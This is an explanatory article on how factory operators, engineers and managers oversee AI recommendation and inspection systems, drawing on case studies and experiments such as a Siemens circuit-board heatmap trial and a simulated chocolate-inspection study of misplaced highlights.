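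Some workers logged the total time for a job without separating out the set-up time, or occasionally "forgot" to log anything. They considered the standard set-up times unrealistic for an average or inexperienced worker. One also complained that the office staff could see everything in the hall through a row of windows, but only a few desks had a view, and Mörike saw people go to the windows only to look for someone from their own team. Even so, such suspicion may have made workers less willing to record what they did.

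Workers also changed the order of their jobs. One machine operator left a job on the board until somebody asked for it, and explained that the job did not suit that machine. The planner saw this as a departure from the schedule, while the operator thought the planner had made a mistake in assigning the job to that machine.

Because of these habits, an AI model trained on the company's records would have few reliable set-up times to learn from, and its recommendations could repeat the assumptions that the workers rejected. A manager might then cite the model as independent support for the plan.

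The company also lacked a good way for workers to report problems to the design engineers. If a technical drawing was wrong, a worker could send it back with a note, and planners used a yellow card to mark urgent cases. On one urgent job, a lathe operator noticed an error in the drawing early enough to avoid the affected areas, but the production team still told the planner that the part was ruined. The planner spent over two hours trying to arrange a replacement, with the customer calling every day, before the operator admitted that the part was fine.

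By then the engineers and the plant manager knew about the drawing, and managers later discussed how to prevent such errors. The operator told Mörike that the workers wanted to show they could think too. It was a bad way to treat a colleague, but it got more attention than a note would have. Two weeks in one company cannot show how common such behaviour is. But when Mörike presented preliminary findings to the staff six months later, they recognised the workarounds and added their own examples.

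### Which machine should the maintainers fix first?

Different priorities cause disagreements even when everyone accepts the facts. *Negotiating Priorities on the Shopfloor* (Kotthaus, Vitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a family-owned German company that makes tools for factory halls and heavy lifting. Its three-person maintenance department covered a site about 170 metres long and had no authority to instruct production workers. Operators and foremen telephoned the maintainers or stopped them as they walked past. If something broke during the late shift, when no maintainer was on duty, the workers tried to fix it themselves or left a paper note.

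Managers, foremen and maintainers met each morning, but about ten people had to share 15 minutes. An operator with a stopped machine wants it repaired first. A manager may care more about a machine that is still running but holds up three orders, and a maintainer may want to finish preventive work, which people notice only when it isn't done.

The researchers worked with employees to develop an app for reporting faults, which the company began using in July 2019. They had intended workers to enter faults directly, but only the foremen had the necessary devices, and the maintainers refused jobs that were not in the app, so workers had to report faults through their foremen. The early interviews had shown a preference for moving decisions about priority to higher production management, but people rarely changed the priority a foreman first entered, and in practice the maintainers decided what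 to do next.

Kotthaus and colleagues followed one production line in one company, and the app did not use AI. But staff would have the same negotiations over a system that predicts breakdowns. If it warned that a bearing would probably fail within a week, maintainers would have to weigh that against repairing a machine that had already stopped. If managers want such warnings to take priority, they probably need to give maintainers time to act on them, as a label on a screen may not be enough.

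Planning raises a similar problem because people need estimates for different purposes. In *Exploring AI Integration in SME Production Planning*, a study of three small and medium-sized German metal-processing companies, Fries, Nießner and colleagues (2025) criticise advanced planning software for treating work as deterministic when it is uncertain in practice. They suggest that AI could estimate processing times and the probability of rework.

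For example, suppose a job takes 60 minutes and has a one in five chance of needing another 45 minutes of rework, so it takes 69 minutes on average. A manager planning a month with hundreds of such jobs can use that average. An operator with another job waiting needs to know that this one will take either 60 minutes or 105. If the software showed both possible times and the chance of rework, the manager and operator could discuss how much spare time to leave, instead of arguing over whether 69 is the right number. The estimates would still depend on workers logging their times honestly, and workers at the company Mörike studied had reasons not to.

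### How managers saw it at a steelworks

*Tata Steel Europe*, a case study by the non-profit Partnership on AI, examines a steelworks in IJmuiden in the Netherlands. The interviews took place in 2018. The plant had the equivalent of about 9,000 full-time employees and made seven million tonnes of steel a year. Profit margins were thin, and a technical director estimated that raw materials cost about 63% of revenue. A small improvement in yield, the share of material that ends up as saleable product, could make a large difference to profit.

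Managers accordingly required each AI project to have an executive sponsor, a measurable target and a clear financial benefit. By late 2018, the company had put about 15 projects into use. Roughly half the benefits came from savings on raw materials and another 30% from better yield, while none came directly from cutting labour. Managers reported that the programme returned five dollars for every dollar invested in its first year. They also credited it with raising earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation by about 13% with the same production staff.

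These results are impressive, but Partnership on AI notes that this measure of earnings also depends on steel prices and the amount sold. Managers' evidence can thus have the same weakness as an operator's experience with cold soap, because something else may have changed at the same time. Results for single projects are easier to interpret. In one project, a product's failure rate on a quality test fell by 95% in three months.

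The case study's interviewers spoke to executives, plant managers, project managers and data scientists but not to operators, so its account of operators is second-hand. The interviewees said operators were proud of expertise they had built up over years and were initially reluctant to trust models that nobody could fully explain. One said that some people always ask, "are you going to replace my expertise?" According to the interviewees, operators tended to accept a model when it worked, for example by warning them of a possible breakdown.

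The case study treats this reluctance mainly as a matter of change management, or getting employees to accept a new way of working. Yet it also reports that some of the plant's sensors were decades old or badly calibrated, and that bad data could make the models' output wrong. An operator who rejected a recommendation may have been attached to old habits or may have known that a sensor was faulty. To find out which, someone would have to ask the operator and check what happened afterwards. The plant's models were mostly simple statistical ones. Those available in late 2026 are far better, but they can still give bad advice if a thermometer reads ten degrees too high.

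Operators also had reason to wonder how the programme would affect their jobs. Many were due to retire within 5 to 15 years, and managers hoped that AI would help make up for the lost experience. The company had cut no jobs because of AI, though some employees expected it to reduce the number of jobs eventually. Workers' objections seem to have depended a good deal on what a system was for. According to Partnership on AI, production crews were more willing to support projects that saved raw materials or stopped a furnace from boiling over than one that used anonymised data about individual workers.

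### Nobody sees the whole system

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same interests. *Challenges in designing a human-centred AI system in manufacturing* (Yamamoto, Álvaro and Sandström, 2024) describes two design workshops at a company in Sweden that makes power distribution equipment. The first, in February 2023, was about software that would raise an alarm when furnace temperatures were abnormal. Engineers, data scientists and technicians took part, but no furnace operators did.

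The participants struggled to decide what should happen after an alarm. A senior operator might diagnose the problem, while a less experienced one would need to call an engineer, and some alarms would be too urgent for either to investigate first. No operators attended, so the group had to guess at much of this. A later workshop about camera checks on an assembly line included operators, and the discussion was more concrete. For instance, the group decided against sending alarms to mobile devices because assembly operators usually work in one place and can see a fixed screen.

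The researchers had also prepared better questions and brought physical models to the second workshop, so the operators' presence may not have been the only reason it went better. Yamamoto and colleagues found that even with all the necessary professions present, nobody understood the whole system. Data scientists mostly understood the data and the model, and the people who would use the system understood the work around it. An operator may not know that a change in lighting can disrupt the camera software, and a data scientist may not know that operators tilt a part towards the light to check it.

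The table below summarises each group's typical viewpoint. It generalises from a handful of companies, and many people will share the concerns of more than one group. The same override can look like good judgement to an operator, an unexplained deviation to an engineer and lost output to a manager. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how well operators oversee the software unless someone also checks which of them were right.

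| Group | What it tries to optimise | What it counts as evidence | What it sees as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | A steady shift, with the machine running and the product acceptable | What they see, hear and feel at the machine, what worked before, and what colleagues tell them | An instruction that ignores the state of the machine or material today |
| Engineers | A process that works as designed and gives the same result whoever is on shift | Measurements, drawings, models and controlled trials | A departure from the specified settings with no recorded reason, or a model that does not fit the measurements |
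| Managers | Output, cost, yield and delivery across the whole plant | Performance indicators, financial results and the status of orders | A missed target, a late order, avoidable scrap or a stoppage that could have waited |

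## What happened when AI assistants were tried in working factories?

The longest trial began in 2021 and ran for two years in two European detergent factories. The factories operated around the clock, usually with two operators to a line, and the lines could switch between more than a hundred detergents. Managers had noticed that some operators ran the lines much faster than others, that many departed from standard procedures, and that operators shared little of what they knew. The managers hoped a cognitive assistant would spread this knowledge, raise output and shorten training.

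*Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* describes four versions that researchers from Delft University of Technology tried with the factories' staff:

| Phase | What people tried | Comments collected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A researcher playing the part of a voice assistant, over a headset at the production line | 18 |
| 2 | A text chatbot much like CLAICA, with a simulated production line | 55 |
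| 3 | A smartphone assistant with live data from the line, advice on speed and some answers from a language model | 60 |
| 4 | A language-model assistant that answered from factory documents and operators' reports | 118 |

The researchers sorted these 251 comments from 40 participants into themes. At least six of the 40 had also taken part in an earlier phase, so the total probably includes some people more than once.

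In the first phase, factory noise interfered with speech, the headsets became uncomfortable, and operators needed shorter conversations. The researchers therefore switched to text and added buttons with suggested replies. They also installed cameras that tracked where people stood along the line, so the chatbot could guess which machine an operator was asking about.

### A speed adviser and a search tool

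In the third phase, the assistant advised operators on how fast to run the line. It used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the data, such as whether the last canister was more than 100 grams above the minimum weight, and the results determine its vote to increase the speed, decrease it or take no action. The researchers trained the model on the line's past data. Each recommendation came with a reason. For example, the assistant might recommend going faster because the last canister was 123 grams over the threshold and the line was running 15 units below the highest speed on record for that product.

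An operator could check both of those numbers and notice what the reason left out. One operator explained that some products have to run slowly because they foam. If the foam didn't affect the weight of the last canister, the assistant could recommend a higher speed for reasons that were accurate but irrelevant. The study gives no figures for how often the advice was right or how often operators followed it.

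In the same phase, the researchers introduced a language model, GPT-3.5, which they then used throughout phase four. The assistant searched two collections, official documents and operators' reports, and gave a separate answer from each, so operators could tell the official procedure from a colleague's remedy. They could also open the passages behind either answer.

To report a problem, an operator entered its location, a description, the cause and the solution. An optional part of the form asked "why?" up to five times to help them look for the root cause. The language model then checked whether the reasoning made sense and agreed with earlier reports, and an employee with administrator rights had to approve the report before the assistant could use it. A person has to read these reports carefully, since a new report may contradict an old one simply because the machine has changed.

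### Finding an old fix and recording a new one

Participants were most positive about looking up past fixes. One operator liked being able to check "What did we do last time with the same problem?" A manager estimated that the factory lost a few hours every week on problems that somebody had already solved. An operator put the loss at about half an hour a day for one team on each line. The two estimates roughly agree, but both are guesses, and nobody measured how much of that time the assistant saved.

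Some of the fixes were not in any manual, and the standard working instructions dated from 2003 or 2004. One operator had restarted a stopped filling machine by pouring water over a canister. An expert should review a fix like this before an assistant recommends it to a beginner, who might pour the water somewhere dangerous.

Participants generally expected beginners to benefit most. They disagreed about whether training would become shorter, and one operator thought new colleagues would become independent sooner but need just as much training. The researchers also noted that beginners would be less able to oversee the language model. An experienced operator might recognise an answer the model had invented, while a beginner who asked because they didn't know the answer would have little to check it against.

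The assistant's usefulness depended on operators writing things down, which they had avoided with earlier tools. About seven years before, the company had bought tablets for documentation, but the staff never adopted them. Operators often didn't use the existing fault-reporting system because they found it unreliable. "It takes so many man-hours, and you just don't have those," one participant said of keeping such systems up to date. But managers said they often saw operators standing idle.

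Managers also wanted reports to include every detail an operator knew about a problem, while operators wanted to finish them quickly. One operator thought an error code and a description would be enough, but another pointed out that some faults have no code. Language models can reduce typing by turning a few spoken phrases into a report, but they cannot detect when a short report leaves out the step that mattered.

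An assistant with few reports in it is also of little use to operators, so they have little reason to add more. One manager worried that people would waste time looking for a fix nobody had recorded, and managers thought two or three bad experiences might be enough to discourage operators.

### One best practice or several?

The disagreement between managers who want one best practice and operators who have their own methods also arose here, but it depended on the task. Operators were fairly open to learning from colleagues how to fix a breakdown, but less keen to share how they tuned a running line for speed.

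One operator doubted that sharing settings would help, because products and line conditions varied and everyone had their own approach. Another wanted to know "if and how other operators have produced at higher speeds". Managers suspected that some operators hid what they knew to protect their position. One operator said managers had accused him of this after a misunderstanding about what the problem was.

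There are good reasons to treat the two kinds of knowledge differently. After a breakdown, everyone can see whether the machine has restarted. The effect of a higher speed is harder to judge, because temperature and raw materials change as well, and an extra stoppage may come hours later. If an operator reveals a fast setting, it may also become the target for every shift.

The researchers eventually focused on breakdowns because everyone could see the benefit. This was a sensible way to keep operators interested, but the study produced less evidence about recommended settings, where operators would most often have to decide whether to override the software.

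### A sticker over the camera

The tracking cameras represented each person on the line as an anonymous figure of 18 points, and factory employees had no access to the data. The workers' council had approved the system, the researchers had put up posters to explain it, and all the operators they spoke to had agreed to it, but someone still covered a camera with a sticker. The factory's managers pressed the researchers to repair the system and carry on, but the researchers took the sticker as a refusal and switched the tracking off.

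Other operators spoke more openly. One refused to take part because of the tracking, while another had no objection and wanted managers to buy enough cameras to cover the whole line. The researchers had consulted the workers' council only at the start, when many details were still vague, and later thought it should have stayed involved. They also suspected that operators might not feel safe objecting in public, so a factory can't take a lack of complaints to mean that everyone accepts a system.

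Most operators worried that managers would watch them or judge their performance unfairly, but most would still share sensitive data, such as their location, if managers could not see it. The researchers had agreed to keep operators anonymous, so the assistant did not show who had written a report. As a result, a colleague who doubted a fix could not ask the person who had tried it.

Operators also had something to lose from better data. When managers asked why a shift had produced so little, operators could say the production figures were wrong. This was probably true sometimes, since the tracking system measured speed inaccurately and occasionally went offline. A reliable system would take away this excuse, so operators might resist it even if its recommendations were good.

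### Better models, but no test on a running line

The detergent study measured perceptions. Most of the later tests lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and nobody used the assistant for long during normal work. The researchers argued that the findings were realistic because they had tested working systems in real factories. This is a good reason to trust the practical complaints. For example, poor Wi-Fi and mobile reception sometimes left operators waiting 30 seconds for an answer, which a laboratory test would have missed. Participants' predictions about training time are much weaker evidence, because nobody followed a new operator through training.

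GPT-3.5 is also very old by late-2026 standards. In *LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the detergent study, Kernan Freire (2025) compared it with six other models on 20 questions about factory material. Some questions required one fact, such as the temperature at which a certain grease needs replenishing. Others were harder, such as what to do about an overloaded turntable when the answer depended on several conditions. Each answer earned one point if it was factually correct, half a point if it had a slight error, and nothing otherwise.

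GPT-3.5 scored 18 out of 20 and GPT-4 scored 19.5. One person marked the 20 answers, so this gap is only weak evidence that GPT-4 was better. The open models, which a factory could run on its own computers, differed much more. Guanaco 65B scored 11, while StableBeluga2, released only months later, scored 19. Current models would probably get almost all of these questions right, but they would still give a wrong answer if they repeated an instruction from 2003 for a machine that somebody had since modified.

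In the second factory, one operator thought it was "faster and easier to ask an expert colleague" nearby than to use the assistant. But on the night shift, each line had only one operator, so the assistant might be most useful when nobody else is around to notice a bad answer.

The dissertation also reports that participants in the CLAICA test who watched a five-minute training video finished no faster than those who did not, rated the chatbot as less usable (45 out of 100 against 60) and found the work more demanding. The video may have raised their expectations of a chatbot that often misunderstood them. The groups took part at different times and places, and the comparison appears to have left out the 12 factory employees, so it is weak evidence against training operators.

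Kernan Freire did not test the assistant with operators running the line in the detergent factory, because the industrial partner considered this too risky. The test therefore did not show how well operators would check the assistant's answers with a stopped machine in front of them.

### Trust without understanding

Operators and managers do not always need to understand a system before they accept it. In *Trust Without Understanding*, Joyce and Nabrzyski (2026) studied a computer vision system at a protein processor whose plants had used very little digital equipment before. The abstract, which appears on AI vendor OwnYourAI's page about the paper, describes nine interviews with the technology provider's staff and the processor's internal project lead. The processor came to treat the system as measuring equipment and hardly thought of it as AI.

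The hardware kept working in a harsh environment, and people saw the system's errors as low-stakes. The company also tested the system with its existing quality control methods, including a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, which checks how much a measurement varies when the same person or different people repeat it.

On the soap line, such a study of a bench scale might have three operators each weigh the same ten bottles twice. If the readings for one bottle differed by a gram while the bottles differed from each other by 20 grams, the scale would be consistent enough to tell them apart. But a scale that always read 10 grams too high would be just as consistent, so the factory would also have to check it against a known weight.

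The interviewees described changing what counted as "accuracy", and even the system's reference values, to keep the system usable. Some adjustment can be reasonable. If two experts disagree by 5 grams about where to trim a piece of food, a camera can't match both to the gram. But a company that keeps widening the limits until the system passes will eventually learn nothing from the test.

Joyce and Nabrzyski conclude that trust does not always require explanations, and their case supports this for the organisation's trust. It doesn't show that operators trusted the system or could tell when it was wrong, because none of the interviewees were operators. The provider's staff also had an interest in describing the system as a success. Experiments on a separate question, whether explanations help people catch errors, have had mixed results.

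### Fewer looks at the product

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection cell at Silverline, in a Turkish kitchen-appliance factory, where operators took part in the evaluation. A robot arm moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of cooker hoods. Software marks possible defects on a screen and sounds an alert, and an operator decides whether to accept the hood. A second robot runs functional tests.

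The average inspection time fell from 82 seconds to 61, and the factory cut the number of operators at the station from three to one. Operators rated the work as significantly less mentally demanding, and eye tracking showed they looked at the product 82% less often. They mentioned less noise and physical effort. But several felt less engaged when the robots took over part of the job, and operators were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI. Their average score for readiness to use new technology was 2.88 with the new cell, compared with 3.18 with manual inspection.

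The defect detector was only about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the illuminated symbols on the buttons for damage. The developers considered this acceptable for a pilot because an operator checked every area the software marked. That check catches false alarms but not defects the software missed. To find those, operators had to look at the rest of the hood, and they were now looking at the product far less.

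The paper doesn't report how many defects the cell missed compared with the three operators before it, so the time saving may have come with lower quality. A newer detector would probably miss fewer defects than this one, whose basic design dates from 2023. An operator would then have even less reason to look at the unmarked areas.

The cell supports the one operator who remains at the station, but the other two no longer work there. Ünal and colleagues describe the cell as supporting operators without replacing them, and they don't report what happened to those two. The cell's developers also evaluated it, and they don't report how many operators answered the questionnaires. The findings about engagement are therefore too limited to estimate how common the feeling is, but they are a reason to ask the same questions elsewhere.

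### When the steel orders changed

A recommendation system can also get worse after a successful start, as happened at Tata Steel's plant in Kalinganagar, India. (The Dutch steelworks in the previous section belonged to the same group.) This account comes from *How a steel plant in India tapped the value of data* by McKinsey, a consulting firm that worked on the project.

Before casting, operators at the plant heat molten steel to more than 1,600 degrees Celsius, and the ideal temperature range is only 15 degrees wide. They have to slow the casting if the steel is too hot, and it can solidify early and lose quality if it is too cool. Using experience and standard formulas, the operators usually got two batches in three into that range. In 2017, data scientists from Tata Steel and McKinsey used two years of records to build a model that recommended heating settings.

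At first, the recommendations consistently put more batches in the range. Then customers began to order a different mix of steels than the training data contained, and the recommendations became faulty. McKinsey doesn't describe the faults, but a simplified example shows how they could arise. If the steels in the old orders cooled by 20 degrees on the way to the casting machine and those in the new orders cooled by 35, a model that still allowed for 20 would deliver the new steel 15 degrees too cold. A batch meant for the middle of the range would end up more than 7 degrees below the range's lower limit.

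The operators stopped following the recommendations. This is one of the few cases in the factory literature where operators clearly rejected advice that had gone wrong, although there is no record of how many bad recommendations they followed first. It probably helped that they could measure the temperature of each batch soon afterwards, whereas an inspector who lets a defect through may not hear about it until a customer complains.

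The plant had begun training about 130 employees in data analysis, but those who tried to repair the model found the problem too difficult. In a second phase, which began in mid-2018, specialists worked more closely with the operators to rebuild it. The specialists watched the operators work, asked about the process, explained how the model worked and fixed practical problems such as faulty computers and hard-to-use screens. After about six months, the new model could recommend settings that would put 90% of batches in the right range.

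Managers then tracked who used the model and celebrated its most devoted users. Within a couple of months, employees went from following 60% of its recommendations to following 85%. McKinsey presents this as a success, and the model later saved $4 million a year. But the percentage, like a count of overrides, doesn't show whether operators rejected the incorrect recommendations. If 90 of every 100 recommendations were correct, the 15 that operators rejected could have included all ten incorrect ones or none of them.

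Tracking and praising operators' use of the model could also make them slower to reject it when the orders next change. The plant would have been safer if it had also praised people who spotted bad recommendations. McKinsey had a commercial reason to emphasise the recovery, though it reports the failure in some detail.

Operators of the plant's blast furnace never became comfortable with a model meant to keep it stable. A manager said they had expected a "magical solution" and lost confidence when the model's first results did not match their beliefs. McKinsey doesn't say whether the operators or the model was right.

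### Records that workers had falsified

Some of the records in a Sri Lankan glove factory were false from the start, unlike the training data at Kalinganagar, which were correct when the plant collected them and later went out of date. Zandi, Young and Kuruppu (2025) report in *AI in Chemical Engineering* that workers at the glove factory tallied production by hand, and that near the end of the third shift some recorded more than they had made to meet the target. The factory also wanted to reduce leftover rubber latex, and workers frequently falsified the records of how much they had used.

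Suppose a batch of gloves should need 100 kilograms of latex but takes 108, and a worker writes down 100. A model trained on such records would estimate zero waste and might recommend preparing 100 kilograms for the next batch, in which case the latex would run out before the batch was finished. An independent measurement, such as weighing the tank before and after each batch, would reveal the error.

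Automation caused conflict there too. A worker who feared losing their job cut the data cable of a newly delivered robot. The company responded by forming a "Robotics Team" of operators, supervisors and engineers and training them to install, run and repair the robots. According to Zandi and colleagues, this turned apprehension into a sense of ownership, and nobody lost their job to the automation. Their short article in a professional magazine gives no figures on morale, output or the accuracy of the records afterwards.

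The operators' knowledge did change the design. Workers used to vibrate the gloves after dipping them in latex, to correct the unevenness of dipping by hand. The robot dipped precisely enough to make this unnecessary. A system that copied experienced workers would have vibrated the gloves too, so the engineers needed to know why the workers did it.

False records also make it harder for operators to oversee a system trained on those records. The worker in the latex example knows that 100 kilograms is too little, but can't explain why to an engineer without admitting that the records are false. If the factory punishes that admission, the worker will probably prepare the extra latex and write down 100 again, adding another false record for the model to learn from.

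## Do explanations help operators catch the AI's mistakes?

An explanation is information shown with a recommendation to indicate why the system made it, such as a coloured map over a photograph or a sentence giving a reason. The protein processor in the previous section came to trust its vision system without explanations, but an operator overseeing a system also has to notice when it is wrong. In the best experiment with factory workers, explanations helped a good deal in noticing errors. In other experiments they helped only if they pointed to the right place, and sometimes they led people to reject a correct judgement.

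### How software makes a heatmap

Most experiments on inspection have used heatmaps, which colour each part of a photograph by how much it affected the software's judgement. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small patch of the photograph with a grey square, run the software again, and repeat this for every patch. Suppose the software gives a soap bottle a 90% chance of being defective. If covering the label lowers this to 30% and covering the cap changes nothing, the heatmap shows the label in red and the cap in blue.

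Running the model hundreds of times is slow, so developers often use Grad-CAM instead. A neural network for images computes many small grids, each recording where a certain pattern, such as an edge or a spot, occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the final score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. It uses these numbers as weights, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the photograph. The grids are often only about ten cells wide, so the heatmaps look blurry.

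A third method compares the photograph with pictures of good products and gives the brightest colours to the pixels that differ most.

All three methods show where the software found something, but not what it found. A red patch on a soap label could mean that the label is crooked, that it is scratched, or that a lamp has slipped and is casting a reflection. A Grad-CAM heatmap is also a simplified reconstruction of what happened inside the network, so it can be wrong even when the network's judgement is right.

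### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, inspected photographs of circuit boards with help from an AI system. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either a quality score from 0 to 100 for each board or the same score with a heatmap. They excluded eight of the 56 workers for running out of time or performing very oddly, which left 22 with the score alone and 26 with the heatmap. Including the eight made little difference to the result.

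Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, so the 48 workers made 9,600 judgements. Twenty-eight boards had a missing, wrong or faulty component. The screen also showed a faultless board of the same type for comparison. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often it was.

The AI was a simple model, trained without any examples of defects, that scored each photograph by its similarity to photographs of faultless boards. With a cut-off score of 90, it correctly classified 169 of the 172 good boards (98.3%) and 26 of the 28 defective ones (92.9%). The average of these two rates, 95.6%, is called balanced accuracy. This is fairer than the share of all boards judged correctly, because a worker who approved every board would judge 86% of them correctly but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

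Workers who saw only the score had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, and those who also saw the heatmap reached 96.3%. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

The workers with only the score therefore did worse than the AI alone, finding 82% of the defects compared with its 93%. A low score meant that something on a crowded board looked unusual, but didn't show where. Workers who couldn't find the problem within a few seconds may have decided there wasn't one. With the heatmap, 19 of the 26 workers beat the AI, although the group's average was less than one percentage point above the AI's result.

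Workers with the heatmap overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without it. Workers with the heatmap accepted 4 of the 130 wrong predictions they saw, and those without it accepted 15 of 110. This is encouraging, but the AI made only five errors in the 200 photographs, giving low scores to three good boards and high scores to two defective ones. Everyone saw the same five boards, so the result could be different with another five.

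The heatmap had a larger effect on how workers treated correct predictions. Workers who saw only the score overruled 6.5% of correct predictions, or about 13 boards each, while workers who also saw the heatmap overruled 1.4%, or about 3 boards each. On average, the heatmap therefore prevented about ten needless overrides and about half an accepted error per worker. Which of these matters more depends on what each kind of mistake costs the factory.

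The heatmap may have helped with the two missed defects because it can show a bright spot where a component should be. The single score summarises the whole photograph, so one small missing component barely lowers it, just as the clogged nozzle on the soap line barely lowered the average bottle weight. The paper doesn't give separate results for those two boards, so this is only a plausible explanation.

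The experiment covered one task and one shift at one factory, and defects were more common than in normal production. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether a bare score was better than no AI. Senoner and colleagues included such a group when they repeated the task online with people who had no experience of the boards. Participants without AI had a balanced accuracy of 72.4%, so even the bare score helped the inexperienced people who received it.

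The table compares the Siemens workers with the online participants and with radiologists, who did a similar task with chest X-rays.

| Participants | Balanced accuracy with score only | Balanced accuracy with heatmap | Balanced accuracy of AI alone | Wrong predictions overruled with score only | Wrong predictions overruled with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 Siemens workers | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
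| 288 online participants | 81.4% | 87.6% | 95.6% | 65.8% | 79.1% |
| 113 radiologists | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Senoner and colleagues argue that heatmaps work because experts can compare the AI's reasoning with what they know. The online results make me doubt that this is the main reason.

 

People who knew nothing about circuit boards gained almost as much from the heatmap (6.3 percentage points) as the Siemens workers did (7.7). The heatmap probably helped mostly by showing both groups which part of the board to compare with the faultless one, and making that comparison requires little tacit knowledge.

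Siemens also funded one of the researchers, and Senoner and colleagues list EthonAI, which sells AI software to manufacturers, as a current affiliation. However, they registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

### Radiologists accepted more of the AI's errors

The radiologists each judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, such as a nodule. Heatmaps improved overall accuracy, but radiologists who saw them overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those who saw just the score. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, so it may be due to chance. Overall accuracy improved because radiologists with heatmaps followed correct predictions more often (82.1% of the time instead of 72.4%). A hospital that measured only accuracy might conclude that heatmaps had improved oversight,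 even though its radiologists had become no better at noticing the AI's errors.

The results probably differ partly because the Siemens workers had a faultless board to compare with, whereas healthy chests vary too much for one X-ray to serve as a reference. A worker who sees a bright spot on a circuit board can quickly check whether the right component is there. A radiologist who sees a bright area on an X-ray still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion.

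The heatmaps also came from different methods: a direct comparison with good boards for the circuit boards, and Grad-CAM for the X-rays. When the researchers made heatmaps of the same X-rays with two other methods, one set closely resembled the Grad-CAM heatmaps (average correlation 0.92) and the other resembled them less (0.63). The two experiments differed in so many ways that it is impossible to say which difference mattered most.

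### A box around the wrong chocolate bar

Researchers must control where highlights appear if they want to test what happens when one is wrong. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) did this with a simulated chocolate factory. In each of two experiments, 30 people, mostly students, had five seconds to decide whether a photograph of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars showed any faulty ones.

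Before each photograph, participants read a verdict, supposedly from an AI, that the chocolate was faulty or okay. In half of the AI-assisted trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers had written the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves so they could choose which errors people would see. The second experiment used only small fractures, which had been the hardest faults to find in the first. The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer.

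| Simulated AI output | Actual state of the chocolate | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", with the box on the fault | Faulty | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| "Faulty", with the box on an intact bar | Faulty | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| "Okay", with no box | Faulty | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| "Faulty", with the box on an intact bar | Intact | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| "Okay", with no box | Intact | 2.8% | 2.2% |

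Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. A box in the right place almost eliminated errors. When the verdict was right but the box was on the wrong bar, participants looked inside the box, found no defect, and more than half the time wrongly decided that the chocolate was fine.

Participants checked the AI's evidence, as good overseers should, but when the evidence was wrong, they mistakenly inferred that the verdict must be wrong too. Eye tracking showed that a misplaced box reduced the time they spent searching the rest of the mould from 2.6 seconds to 1.6. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of these trials, compared with 75% when there was no box.

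The boxes still cut the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correct boxes were far more common than misplaced ones. If the rates in the table stayed the same, more than half of the boxes on faulty moulds would have to be misplaced before they did more harm than good. But if a highlighting method always misplaced the box for one type of fault, operators could miss that fault more often even while the factory's overall results improved.

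When the AI wrongly flagged an intact mould, adding a red box did no harm, and participants dismissed the false verdict about a second faster than they did without one. The box was easy to check because a chocolate bar either has a fracture or it doesn't. According to Müller and colleagues, earlier studies of tasks such as searching military images found that false highlights could persuade people that something harmless was a target. A soap label tilted by one degree is closer to those cases, since a red box around it might make the tilt look worse than it is.

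The boxes also didn't help when the simulated AI missed a fault, because it then marked nothing. Participants missed about half of these faults in either condition. The Turkish inspection cell in the previous section had the same weakness.

These experiments are a limited guide to factories. The participants were not trained inspectors, two-thirds of the moulds contained a fault, and only 70% of the simulated AI's outputs were correct. Inspection systems in late 2026 make far fewer errors. Operators using them would see fewer misplaced highlights, but each one might be more likely to mislead them, because people rely more on highlights that are usually right.

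The Siemens result looks unusually favourable compared with the wider literature. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that heatmaps sometimes improved performance but quite often had no effect or made it worse. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, also describes earlier findings as inconsistent.

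### What different staff want explained

Heatmaps help little when software recommends a machine setting. A common alternative is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. On the soap line, SHAP might show that most of the recommended change in valve time came from the average bottle weight and a little from the soap temperature.

*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on systems that involve workers, argues that data scientists can interpret explanations from tools such as SHAP, but operators can rarely act on them. One of its examples is a system that monitors workers' fatigue. SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. A dashboard displays physiological signs and a fatigue score but doesn't suggest what the worker or a supervisor should change.

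In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) asked staff at the German plastics company REHAU what they would want from a planned system that would recommend settings for an extruder, a machine that melts plastic and pushes it through an opening. The system would use if-then rules learned from past production. A simple rule might be "If the plastic is between 190 and 200 degrees and the pressure is falling, raise the speed by 2%." The system could show an operator the rule it had used, how accurate that rule had been, and the past cases behind it.

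The interviewees thought operators would want explanations of two or three sentences, available on request, without graphs or formulas. No more than about four rules should apply to any one situation. Process engineers would want to study the entire model, preferably with no more than 15 to 20 rules, so they could also use it to improve the process. Managers were more interested in the causes of recurring errors. The data scientists would accept a model that nobody could fully explain if it passed strict statistical tests.

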